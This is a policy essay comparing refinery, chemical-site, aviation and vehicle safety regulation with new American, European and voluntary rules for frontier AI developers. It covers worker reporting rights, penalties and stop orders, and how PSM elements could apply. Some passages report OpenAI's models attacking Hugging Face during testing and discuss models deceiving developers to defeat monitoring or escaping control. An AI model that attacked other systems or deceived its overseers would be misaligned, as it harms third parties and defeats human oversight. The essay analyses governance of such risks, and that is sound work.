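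The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports that refineries complied with the 2017 rule "with significant improvements in safety performance", though significant upsets continued. Even if performance did improve, worker participation may not be the cause, because the rule also introduced new engineering reviews and stricter hazard analyses. California has only 11 refineries, far too few to isolate the effect of participation using explosion counts.

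The rule requires refineries to document every recommendation to shut down, every shutdown, and every written hazard report with the employer's response. Researchers could use these records to test whether refineries that fix reported hazards quickly later have fewer leaks. The number of reports would be a poor measure by itself, because a refinery with no reports may have no hazards, or it may have staff who do not report them, as Esso did before Longford.

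Richmond is still good evidence that workers can know about a specific danger that managers have not dealt with. An inspector can learn about such dangers from workers even if participation does not lower the accident rate.

### Employers' objections

The petroleum association mainly argues that federal labour law prevents a state from letting the union alone choose who participates in safety programs, because employers and unions must bargain over participation. It also says that parts of the rule are unclear and would undermine safety. The settlement text would have let an employer go ahead if a union failed to name a representative or the representative did not turn up, which suggests a practical worry about delay. That provision is sensible because a hazard analysis should not wait indefinitely for one person. A deadline for naming a representative would solve the problem without letting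 managers choose one.

The federal government describes parts of the 2024 rule as unnecessary burdens. Meetings and training take operators away from their units, and a needless shutdown can be expensive. But a good hazard analysis needs operators to take part anyway, so the extra cost should fall mostly on firms that have been leaving them out.

The objection about trade secrets is the easiest to answer. California gives workers access to trade secrets but lets the employer require a confidentiality agreement, much as PSM does. The agreement has to let workers report to the regulator, or it would defeat their right to do so.

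### The four rights at an AI developer

At a frontier AI developer, a right to know would cover the results of dangerous-capability tests, the company's risk assessments and its incident records. Staff would not need access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which the company has good reason to guard from theft. Consultation would mean including the people who ran the tests in the meeting where the company decides whether to release a model, and recording any disagreement.

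A right to stop work might let the engineer in charge of a training run pause it when a model behaves dangerously. Pausing a run is usually physically safer than shutting down a refinery unit, because the developer can resume from a saved copy. The main objections are the expense of idle computers and the delay. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks already use could do harm, so that decision may belong with senior managers.

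California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals mainly with the right to report. Since January 2026, a developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

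SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An inspector could check the dates on all of these, as a refinery inspector can check the 30-day replies that California requires. SB 53 gives staff no right to join a risk assessment or stop a training run.

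### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

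The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak says OpenAI verbally blamed the firing on how Korbak had communicated with METR, and responds that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

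Wang's case concerned an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that Wang had access to it for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported within minutes having opened a sensitive message by accident. The three deny leaking to the press and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

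The public can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because someone can break an information policy while doing safety work in good faith. The two sides disagree most clearly about the policies. OpenAI calls them clear, while the letter says the company was still developing them during the Hugging Face investigation. An inspector with legal access could compare each policy's date and wording with the messages in question, and check how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

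SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak's messages to METR as such, because it does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. A mandatory participation plan could fill this gap by stating in advance what staff may share with an evaluator and who must approve it. The researchers ask OpenAI for clear rules of this kind, which would also help the company protect its legitimate secrets.

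### Who counts as a worker

SB 53's reporting protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover an engineer on another team who discovers a danger, or a contractor who tests models. California's refinery rule is better on this point because it lets contractors' employees refuse dangerous tasks and report hazards anonymously.

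Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small team. If only five people have seen a test result, an anonymous report about it must have come from one of them. Many AI staff also own shares in their company. A researcher with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 if a report cut the share price by 10 per cent, whereas a refinery operator's wage does not fall when an inspector finds a thin pipe. But a sought-after researcher can find another job more easily than an operator in a town with one refinery. Some AI staff are evidently willing to speak, since the letter mentions a petition on AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

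When workers are afraid to report hazards, an inspector learns less from their silence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that staff know of a serious hazard the company has not fixed, and an inspector interviews ten people who would know. If each would have a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it and none of them does, the chance that the hazard exists falls to about 3 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance of mentioning it to 5 per cent, the same silence lowers the chance that the hazard exists only to about 37 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because colleagues tend to keep quiet for the same reasons.

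The inspector should choose the interviewees and include contractors. The inspector should ask each of them which test result worried them most before the last release, whom they told and what changed, and then look for the messages in which they raised the concern. Former employees may speak more freely because they no longer need the company's goodwill, but some will have a grievance, and their knowledge of its models can be out of date within months.

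## Penalties and orders to stop operating

In every regime, an inspector who finds a hazard usually starts by telling the firm what is wrong and expecting a correction. The regimes differ in what happens if the firm does not make it. European authorities must shut a site whose preventive measures are seriously deficient. OSHA can fine the employer but needs a court order to stop the work. The FAA can restrict or withdraw the certificates that a company needs to fly or sell aircraft.

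### Bans under Seveso III

A Seveso authority must send the operator its conclusions and a list of necessary actions within four months of an inspection, then ensure that the operator takes those actions within a reasonable period. If the inspection finds an important breach, the authority must inspect again within six months. Each member state sets its own penalties, but the European Union requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

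Under Article 19, member states must prohibit the use of a site, or any part of it, where the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". When judging this, they must consider serious failures to carry out the actions an inspection identified. They may also ban operation if the operator has not sent in a required document on time. The operator can appeal. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) imposes the same duty in Britain, where the authority serves the operator with a notice that gives reasons.

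Nine member states banned operation at 67 sites in 2019–2022, according to the European Commission. That is 0.6 per cent of all Seveso sites over four years, or about one site in 660 each year. In its report for 2015–2018, the Commission noted that most states had not banned operation at any site and that authorities generally preferred warnings and corrective action. Governments recorded 8,207 coercive measures in those years, but the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93 per cent of them, so the total is a poor guide to practice elsewhere. Slovakia's sanctions for the period came to €25,250.

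The Commission does not give reasons for the 67 bans. The best evidence on reasons comes from *Survey on Enforcement* (Domján 2021), which asked authorities in 19 countries how they used Article 19 in an overlapping period. The survey found 38 bans in five years. At least 13 bans, some perhaps from before those five years, followed an accident. Germany, which has the most Seveso sites, answered only "many".

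When respondents described the deficiency, it was usually physical. At a Hungarian fertilizer plant, inspectors smelled hydrogen sulphide leaking from a tank and found dead birds around it. They had the process shut down immediately, and a court later upheld the ban.

None of the bans that respondents described clearly rested on the quality of a management system alone. In the closest case, apparently from Croatia, inspectors stopped a petrochemical operator that was working with dangerous substances without an approved safety report. The operator later got the approval and resumed work. The inspectors could prove the breach from the file and did not need to show that anyone had managed the site badly.

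A Belgian respondent thought it would be very difficult to ban operation over procedural faults without "a real, tangible safety problem". Belgium considers a ban only for very poor performers that have not responded to tougher inspections. A German respondent would not rely on a lack of competence, because it is hard to demonstrate in court. The Hungarian authority tried to close a whole plant, citing ageing equipment and a lack of the staff and materials needed for safe operation, but a court annulled the decision for insufficient proof.

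Fifteen respondents had no fixed criteria for a serious deficiency. Romania wrote criteria into law in 2021, including failing to perform a risk analysis and omitting required information about the SMS from a safety report. Such a list should make a ban easier to defend on appeal. But an operator can fix an omission by adding the missing pages, so these criteria identify poor paperwork more reliably than neglect of the plant itself.

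### OSHA's fines and the Texas City refinery

OSHA normally issues a citation with a fine and a date for correcting the violation. Congress caps the fines, and OSHA (2026) lists these maximums for the year:

| Violation | Maximum fine in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serious | $16,550 per violation |
| Repeat or wilful | $165,514 per violation |
| Failure to correct by the deadline | $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days |

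These are still the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price index that the law uses to raise them. Many employers pay less than the maximum, since reductions for their size and other factors can lower the penalty for a serious violation to as little as $1,085.

The government must petition a federal district court to stop work at a plant. According to OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the court can act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. A leaking vessel might meet that test, but an overdue hazard analysis almost never would. An American plant with a deficient safety management system and no visible emergency therefore faces fines rather than closure.

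Fatal accidents continued at BP's Texas City refinery after OSHA penalized the company. An explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005, and OSHA fined BP $21 million, a record at the time. BP also agreed to have an independent auditor evaluate its process safety management and to carry out every feasible recommendation. OSHA records four more deaths between July 2006 and October 2008. One worker died when the top blew off a pressure vessel, and the other three died in more ordinary accidents, such as an electrocution.

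By the agreement's deadline in September 2009, BP had not corrected everything. OSHA issued 270 notices of failure to correct and 439 citations for new, wilful violations. The US Department of Labor calculated the fine for the 270 notices at $7,000 a day for 30 days each, or $56.7 million. Its lawyers then found that 29 of the notices were duplicates, which left 241 notices and a fine of $50.6 million. BP paid all of it under a 2010 settlement.

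BP paid a further $13 million in 2012 to resolve 409 of the 439 wilful citations, according to the US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. OSHA withdrew 110 of them after BP produced documents showing that the equipment was not covered by the PSM standard, was out of service or followed good engineering practice.

The three payments came to about $84.6 million. BP's worldwide revenue was more than $200 billion a year at the time, so the comparison is:

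*$84.6 million / $200 billion ≈ 0.04 per cent*

That amount, from seven years of enforcement, is less than four hours of revenue. At 2026 rates, penalties for the 241 failures to correct could reach $120 million, still less than six hours of revenue.

Managers are more likely to weigh a fine against the cost of the repair than against revenue. In the 2010 settlement, BP committed $500 million to safety at the refinery, ten times the fine for not having done the work. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine, unless it expected OSHA to keep coming back. OSHA did come back, and the settlement added independent monitors and quarterly progress reports. By July 2012, OSHA had verified that BP had corrected all the failures, which the record fine of 2005 and an audited agreement had not achieved in four years. The closer monitoring may have mattered more than the bigger fine,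 but it's impossible to separate their effects based on one refinery.

### FAA certificates and the Boeing door plug

An airline needs an operating certificate, a manufacturer needs a production certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA can suspend or revoke any of these certificates. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and an appeal normally puts the order on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency. The FAA can therefore ground a dangerous airline immediately without going to court.

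Revoking Boeing's production certificate would be much harder to consider, because Boeing is one of the world's two main makers of large airliners and airlines everywhere depend on its aircraft. The FAA has used narrower restrictions instead.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, but nobody made the required record of its removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back. Audits of records are least likely to catch unrecorded changes like this one.

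Boeing already ran an SMS under a voluntary FAA programme. At the time, an expert panel ordered by Congress after the two MAX crashes was examining the company's safety culture. It reported in February 2024 that Boeing's SMS procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that not all employees understood their role in the system. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The panel had done most of its work before the blowout, so hindsight probably had little influence on these findings. They are among the best evidence that a large, well-funded firm can have sound SMS procedures that its workforce does not fully use.

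The NTSB completed its investigation in June 2025. Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports that investigators linked the failure to the missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. The board also found the voluntary SMS inadequate and criticized the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts.

The FAA had responded within weeks of the accident by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Reuters reporters Shepardson and Catchpole call the cap unprecedented and note that a planemaker receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery. A production limit therefore directly affects a manufacturer's cash. The cap had little effect at first because investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production well below it in 2024. Boeing did not reach 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025.

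Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. The agency supported a further increase to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that by September a wing shortage was slowing Boeing's progress to that rate.

The proposed fine was small compared with the revenue a production cap could delay. In September 2025 the FAA sought $3.1 million from Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the blowout, according to Value The Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. At an illustrative price of $50 million per MAX, delivering 38 a month would bring in $1.9 billion, so the fine equals a little over an hour of revenue. A cap that delayed a single aircraft would delay about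 16 times as much money as the fine.

The FAA also controlled who could issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and FAA inspectors issued them instead. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of them in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. The FAA (2026) then restored Boeing's authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data showing consistent production quality.

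The change took effect on 20 July 2026, ten months before the May 2027 deadline for Boeing's compulsory SMS. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the agency will keep monitoring the company's safety management and safety culture, but the FAA based its decision on aircraft production data. Such data are harder to fake than a manual, but they are weak evidence about rare failures because eight good months could easily pass without another unrecorded removal of a critical part.

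### Why a rarely used power can still work

Dutch authorities announce a ban before they impose it. The Dutch respondent to Domján's survey reported that companies had stopped the activities themselves after the announcement, so no ban took effect. Official counts of bans do not include such cases.

The effect of a fine or an order to stop operating depends on what a manager expects to happen after ignoring an inspector. Suppose a plant earns $1 million a day, and refusing to fix a fault carries a 10 per cent chance of a 60-day closure. The expected loss is $6 million, so a manager who cared only about money would spend up to that amount on the repair. Under OSHA's caps, one wilful violation plus 30 days of failure to correct costs at most $662,014, even if the fine is certain. OSHA can reach $6 million only by citing many violations or returning repeatedly, as it did at Texas City.

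The 0.6 per cent figure could therefore reflect a strong deterrent, or authorities that overlook bad sites or avoid confrontation. Telling these apart would require knowing how often operators ignored serious findings and what happened next. For an outsider judging one site, a ban is strong evidence of trouble, but the absence of a ban is almost no evidence of competence, because more than 99 per cent of sites receive none in a given four-year period.

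Regulators have good reasons to hesitate before closing a firm over organizational faults. European sites have about 1.4 major accidents per thousand each year. Even if bad management multiplied the risk by ten, closing 70 badly managed sites for a year would prevent only about one accident. The owners and workers at the other 69 would bear the cost of closure even though no major accident would have happened there. The regulator may also be wrong about the faults. OSHA withdrew a quarter of its wilful citations against BP, and an order to close the refinery based on those citations would have been difficult to undo fairly.

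A law can reduce this difficulty by tying closure to a missed deadline, which is easier to prove than poor management. Article 19 does this in part by requiring states to consider whether an operator has acted on inspection findings. If an inspector had given Esso a deadline for finishing its postponed hazard study at Longford, a court would have had to decide only whether Esso had missed it. The closure order could have covered Gas Plant 1 and left the other two plants running.

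### What an AI developer would have to stop

A refinery ordered to stop operating shuts down its process units. A regulator could order a frontier AI developer to stop training a model, stop using it inside the company, or stop offering it to the public, and each order would address a different danger.

| Order | What it would prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training | Further growth in the model's capabilities | Use or theft of copies that already exist |
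| Halt internal use | Harm from the model's work on the company's own systems and research | Use by customers, and theft |
| Halt public release | Misuse by new customers | Internal use, testing and theft |

An order against public release is the easiest to check, because any customer can see whether the model is available. But it would not prevent an event like the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. To prevent that kind of harm, a regulator would need the power to restrict testing and internal use. It would also need access to the developer's logs, since outsiders can't see which models the developer's staff run.

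A halt to internal use should exempt people investigating the fault. In imminent-danger cases, American courts can bar everyone from a workplace except those needed to remove the danger. An AI developer may similarly need to run a model in a secure environment to find out what went wrong.

If a developer's computers cost $5 million a day, a 30-day halt to training would cost $150 million, far more than the fines in most AI statutes. The regulator would have to stop the developer from continuing the same work under another name, perhaps by monitoring each project's use of computing power. A limit on growth, modelled on the Boeing cap, would be milder. The developer could keep training at its current scale but could not start a larger run until it had corrected the deficiency.

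The timing of an order to stop operating matters more for AI than for a refinery. Closing a refinery removes most of the danger once the staff have made its contents safe, but a trained model is still dangerous after a shutdown if someone steals it. The regulator might also have to give hospitals and other users time to replace a model before the developer withdraws it. If the developer has already published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to withdraw the model would come too late.

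## What AI developers are already required to do

California, New York and Illinois have passed the American laws that come closest to an SMS mandate for frontier AI developers. All three rely on a "frontier AI framework", the developer's own published policy on severe risks. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

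California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

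A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its response to incidents and its use of outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. California therefore enforces both planning and follow-through, as Coglianese and Lazer thought governments would usually have to. But the developer decides how much to promise. The state can penalize a developer for continuing to train a model past a test score at which it pledged to stop, but it has little to enforce if the developer pledged only to "consider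 further safeguards". The maximum penalty for one violation is also less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

Publication partly makes up for this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so anyone can compare the two versions and see which commitments it has weakened. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

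When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. The summary is the nearest equivalent to the pre-startup safety review in PSM, but the developer may publish it on the day of release and nobody has to approve it. The developer also sends the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

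New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework on the same ten topics, but developers must describe their practices "in detail". Penalties rise to $3 million for violations after the first.

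The RAISE Act also has a requirement that resembles a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but doesn't have to cover safety, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The more promising provision creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which the developers pay for. The office can make rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. It could therefore ask for much better evidence without waiting for the legislature, although the act gives it no power to inspect a developer.

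### Incidents that developers must report

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that already has convincing evidence therefore can't gain time by delaying formal confirmation. Both states require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

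The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and it is narrow. In both states, it covers theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

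A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident until somebody was hurt. The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable either, since it happened during testing and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Near misses are the most common evidence about rare disasters. PSM requires employers to investigate them, but the state laws leave most of them to the developer's discretion.

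The public will learn little about the incidents that do qualify. Both states keep individual reports confidential and will publish anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few developers, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without identifying the company.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It resembles the other two laws and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency. Developers must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026).

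From 1 January 2028, a large developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The framework duties also begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then, developers will have published frameworks for California.

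*Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, describes a requirement to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days. This would give outsiders more information than PSM compliance audits, which stay in the employer's files.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audit does add an independent check, but it checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose a framework commits the company to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the results reached the people who decided on the release, but a developer whose tests were too easy would still pass. Canada's compliance audits of railways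 had the same limitation.

If an Illinois auditor used the recommendations to criticize weak tests, the public would have much better evidence. The law allows this, but a company that chooses its own auditor is unlikely to encourage it.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

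Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against it getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
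4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is closer in structure to a safety management system than any of the state laws are. It includes the checking and senior review that Seveso III requires and PSM mostly lacks. The external auditor is also supposed to judge whether controls work, which is harder and more useful than checking compliance with a framework.

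The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

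The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors might be useful in writing the standards, but they would then be partly checking their own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline set so far without anyone having tested any of its controls.

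Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, a point that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also treats as central to the agreement. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. State law could give it some force in the meantime. California could penalize a developer that wrote the four layers into its published framework and then ignored them. A developer that falsely claimed to have working controls might also violate the California and New York bans on misleading statements.

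Signing the Accord is weak evidence of competence, even though it was voluntary, because signing required little of the companies before anyone had written the standards. The auditors' findings could be much more informative if the companies publish them, but the dates announced in December don't include one for publication.

### Federal tests and European duties

Federal officials examine some frontier models. Under agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced in May 2026, the government can evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, cut from 90 in an earlier draft after industry objected, PPC Land reports. These reviews cover the model rather than the company that built it, so a badly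 run company could pass with a model that happened to behave well.

The government has also shown that it can keep a model off the market. In June it effectively withdrew two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by subjecting them to export controls, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before release, according to Fortune (2026). That is a stronger sanction than any in the state laws. But the administration has kept its framework for evaluating models private, so developers can't prepare for its criteria and outsiders can't tell what standards a cleared model has met. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

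The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a written safety and security framework. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing, so Europe comes closest to having the inspection and enforcement powers of the older regimes.

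### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

A developer can also get its AI management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires the organization to define which activities the management system covers, adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its AI on people and society, and audit and improve the management system. An annex lists 38 controls, including a way for staff to report concerns, and the organization must justify leaving any of them out.

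Certification usually has two stages. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the management system is ready for a full audit. They then interview staff and sample records to check that the organization follows its documented procedures. For example, an auditor might pick one AI product and ask for its risk assessment, the name of the person who approved it and evidence that the agreed controls are in place. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits each year.

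Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Google and Microsoft hold certificates covering some of their cloud services and AI products. The stated scope matters because a certificate for a workplace assistant might not cover the team that trains the underlying model.

ISO/IEC 42001 is general enough to apply to a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications. It sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A certificate is therefore fair evidence that a developer has an orderly process within the certified scope, but weak evidence that it can manage catastrophic risk. The studies of OHSAS 18001 also give reason to suspect a selection effect, and no comparable study has established that the standard reduces harm.

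### Automated driving

Vehicle regulators already examine the safety management systems of companies that build AI, which makes automated driving the closest precedent. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive a car within its motorway lane without requiring the person in the driver's seat to watch the road. To get approval, the manufacturer must show the authority that it has effective processes for design, testing, release and fault tracking. It must also have effective communication channels between the teams responsible for safety and cybersecurity, monitor incidents after sale, and run periodic independent internal audits.

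The authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the vehicle tested. It can refuse approval if either the company's processes or the vehicle falls short. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to explain how it decides that a model is ready and let an official check both the decision and the model.

A draft UN regulation would extend this approach to automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver. It combines an audit of the safety management system with a safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations enter into force at least six months after adoption, so no manufacturer could obtain an approval under this one in 2026.

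American regulators give no such approval for cars, since manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards. But California requires permits for driverless vehicles. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing a danger to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Like most of the Seveso bans that respondents described, the suspension was based on a visible danger and not on a judgement about management.

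The tests in this precedent would be hard to copy for frontier models. A driving system has one job on defined kinds of road, so an authority can list the situations it must handle, but people use a frontier model for almost anything. The examination of the company's processes should be easier to copy, because an official can check whether a developer tracks faults and controls releases without predicting every use of the model.

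### Features of the older regimes that are missing

| Rule | Hazard analysis | Accountable executive | Change control | Worker role | Audit | Government inspection | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Report on new or substantially modified models | Protected reports | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Report on new or substantially modified models | No | No | No | Only a ban on operating without a disclosure statement |
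| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic-risk assessments | None reported | None reported | Whistleblower protection | Independent, yearly from 2028 | None reported | None reported |
| White House Accord | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Board committee, no named executive | No | No | Internal team and external auditor | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk assessments | No | No general procedure | No right to be consulted | Not by an independent auditor | Documents, interviews and model evaluations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
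| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments | Duties on top management | Control of planned changes | Channel for concerns | Internal and by the certifier | No | Loss of certificate only |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety analysis of the driving system | No | Controlled release, and approval of modifications | No | Internal, and by the approval authority | Yes | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |

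The biggest omission from American AI law is government inspection. An OSHA inspector can examine a refinery, but the California and New York offices that receive developers' documents have no right under these acts to pick a model, read the messages about its release and interview the people who tested it. An attorney general can seek evidence in a lawsuit, but usually only after somebody suspects a violation. Illinois's auditors may fill part of this gap from 2028 if they can see more than the documents the developer selects.

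No American authority has to judge a developer's framework before the developer trains or releases a model, as a Seveso authority must do with the safety report of a new upper-tier site. But the public, including rival companies and researchers, can read the framework, while neighbours of an American refinery usually can't read the equivalent document. These readers can point out vague commitments, but they can't see what happens inside the company.

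Change control requirements are also much weaker for AI developers than for chemical plants. California and New York require a report for a new or substantially modified model, but the developer sets the criteria for "substantially". A developer could replace the software that monitors a model, or give the model access to more of the company's own systems, without necessarily having to report it. Under PSM, even replacing a steel valve with a brass one can require a review beforehand.

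AI developers do not have to make a named person responsible for accepting a risk. New York requires contact people who can answer the state's inquiries, and the Accord has a board committee, but neither is the same as aviation's accountable executive. After a harmful release, an outsider might learn that a committee had reviewed the release but still not be able to find out who decided the risk was acceptable.

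## The fourteen process safety elements applied to an AI developer

A legislature that wanted to fill these gaps could borrow from process safety management (PSM), whose fourteen elements are specific enough for an inspector to check one by one. No American law applies them to AI, so any version for AI developers is a proposal. For each element, the proposal has to define a duty, a record that an inspector could request, and a test of whether staff use it.

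Several of the resulting duties resemble practices that OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names AI standards and AI laws as its models, but not PSM, so matching the company's practices to PSM's elements is also part of the proposal. Like a refinery's manuals, these documents are better evidence of what the company intends than of what its staff do.

### What the model is and what it can reach

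Process safety information would become a file that the developer keeps on each system it runs, covering the model, its training data, the tools it can use, and the accounts and networks it can reach. Access matters as much as the model, because a model that could only answer questions in a chat window can delete a database once it has an administrator's password.

Many of the items in the eCFR text have a reasonable counterpart:

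| PSM requires information on | An AI developer would document |
|---|---|
| Toxicity and reactivity | Results of dangerous-capability tests, and known tendencies such as deception |
| Accidental mixing of materials | Combinations of tools and data that are more dangerous together |
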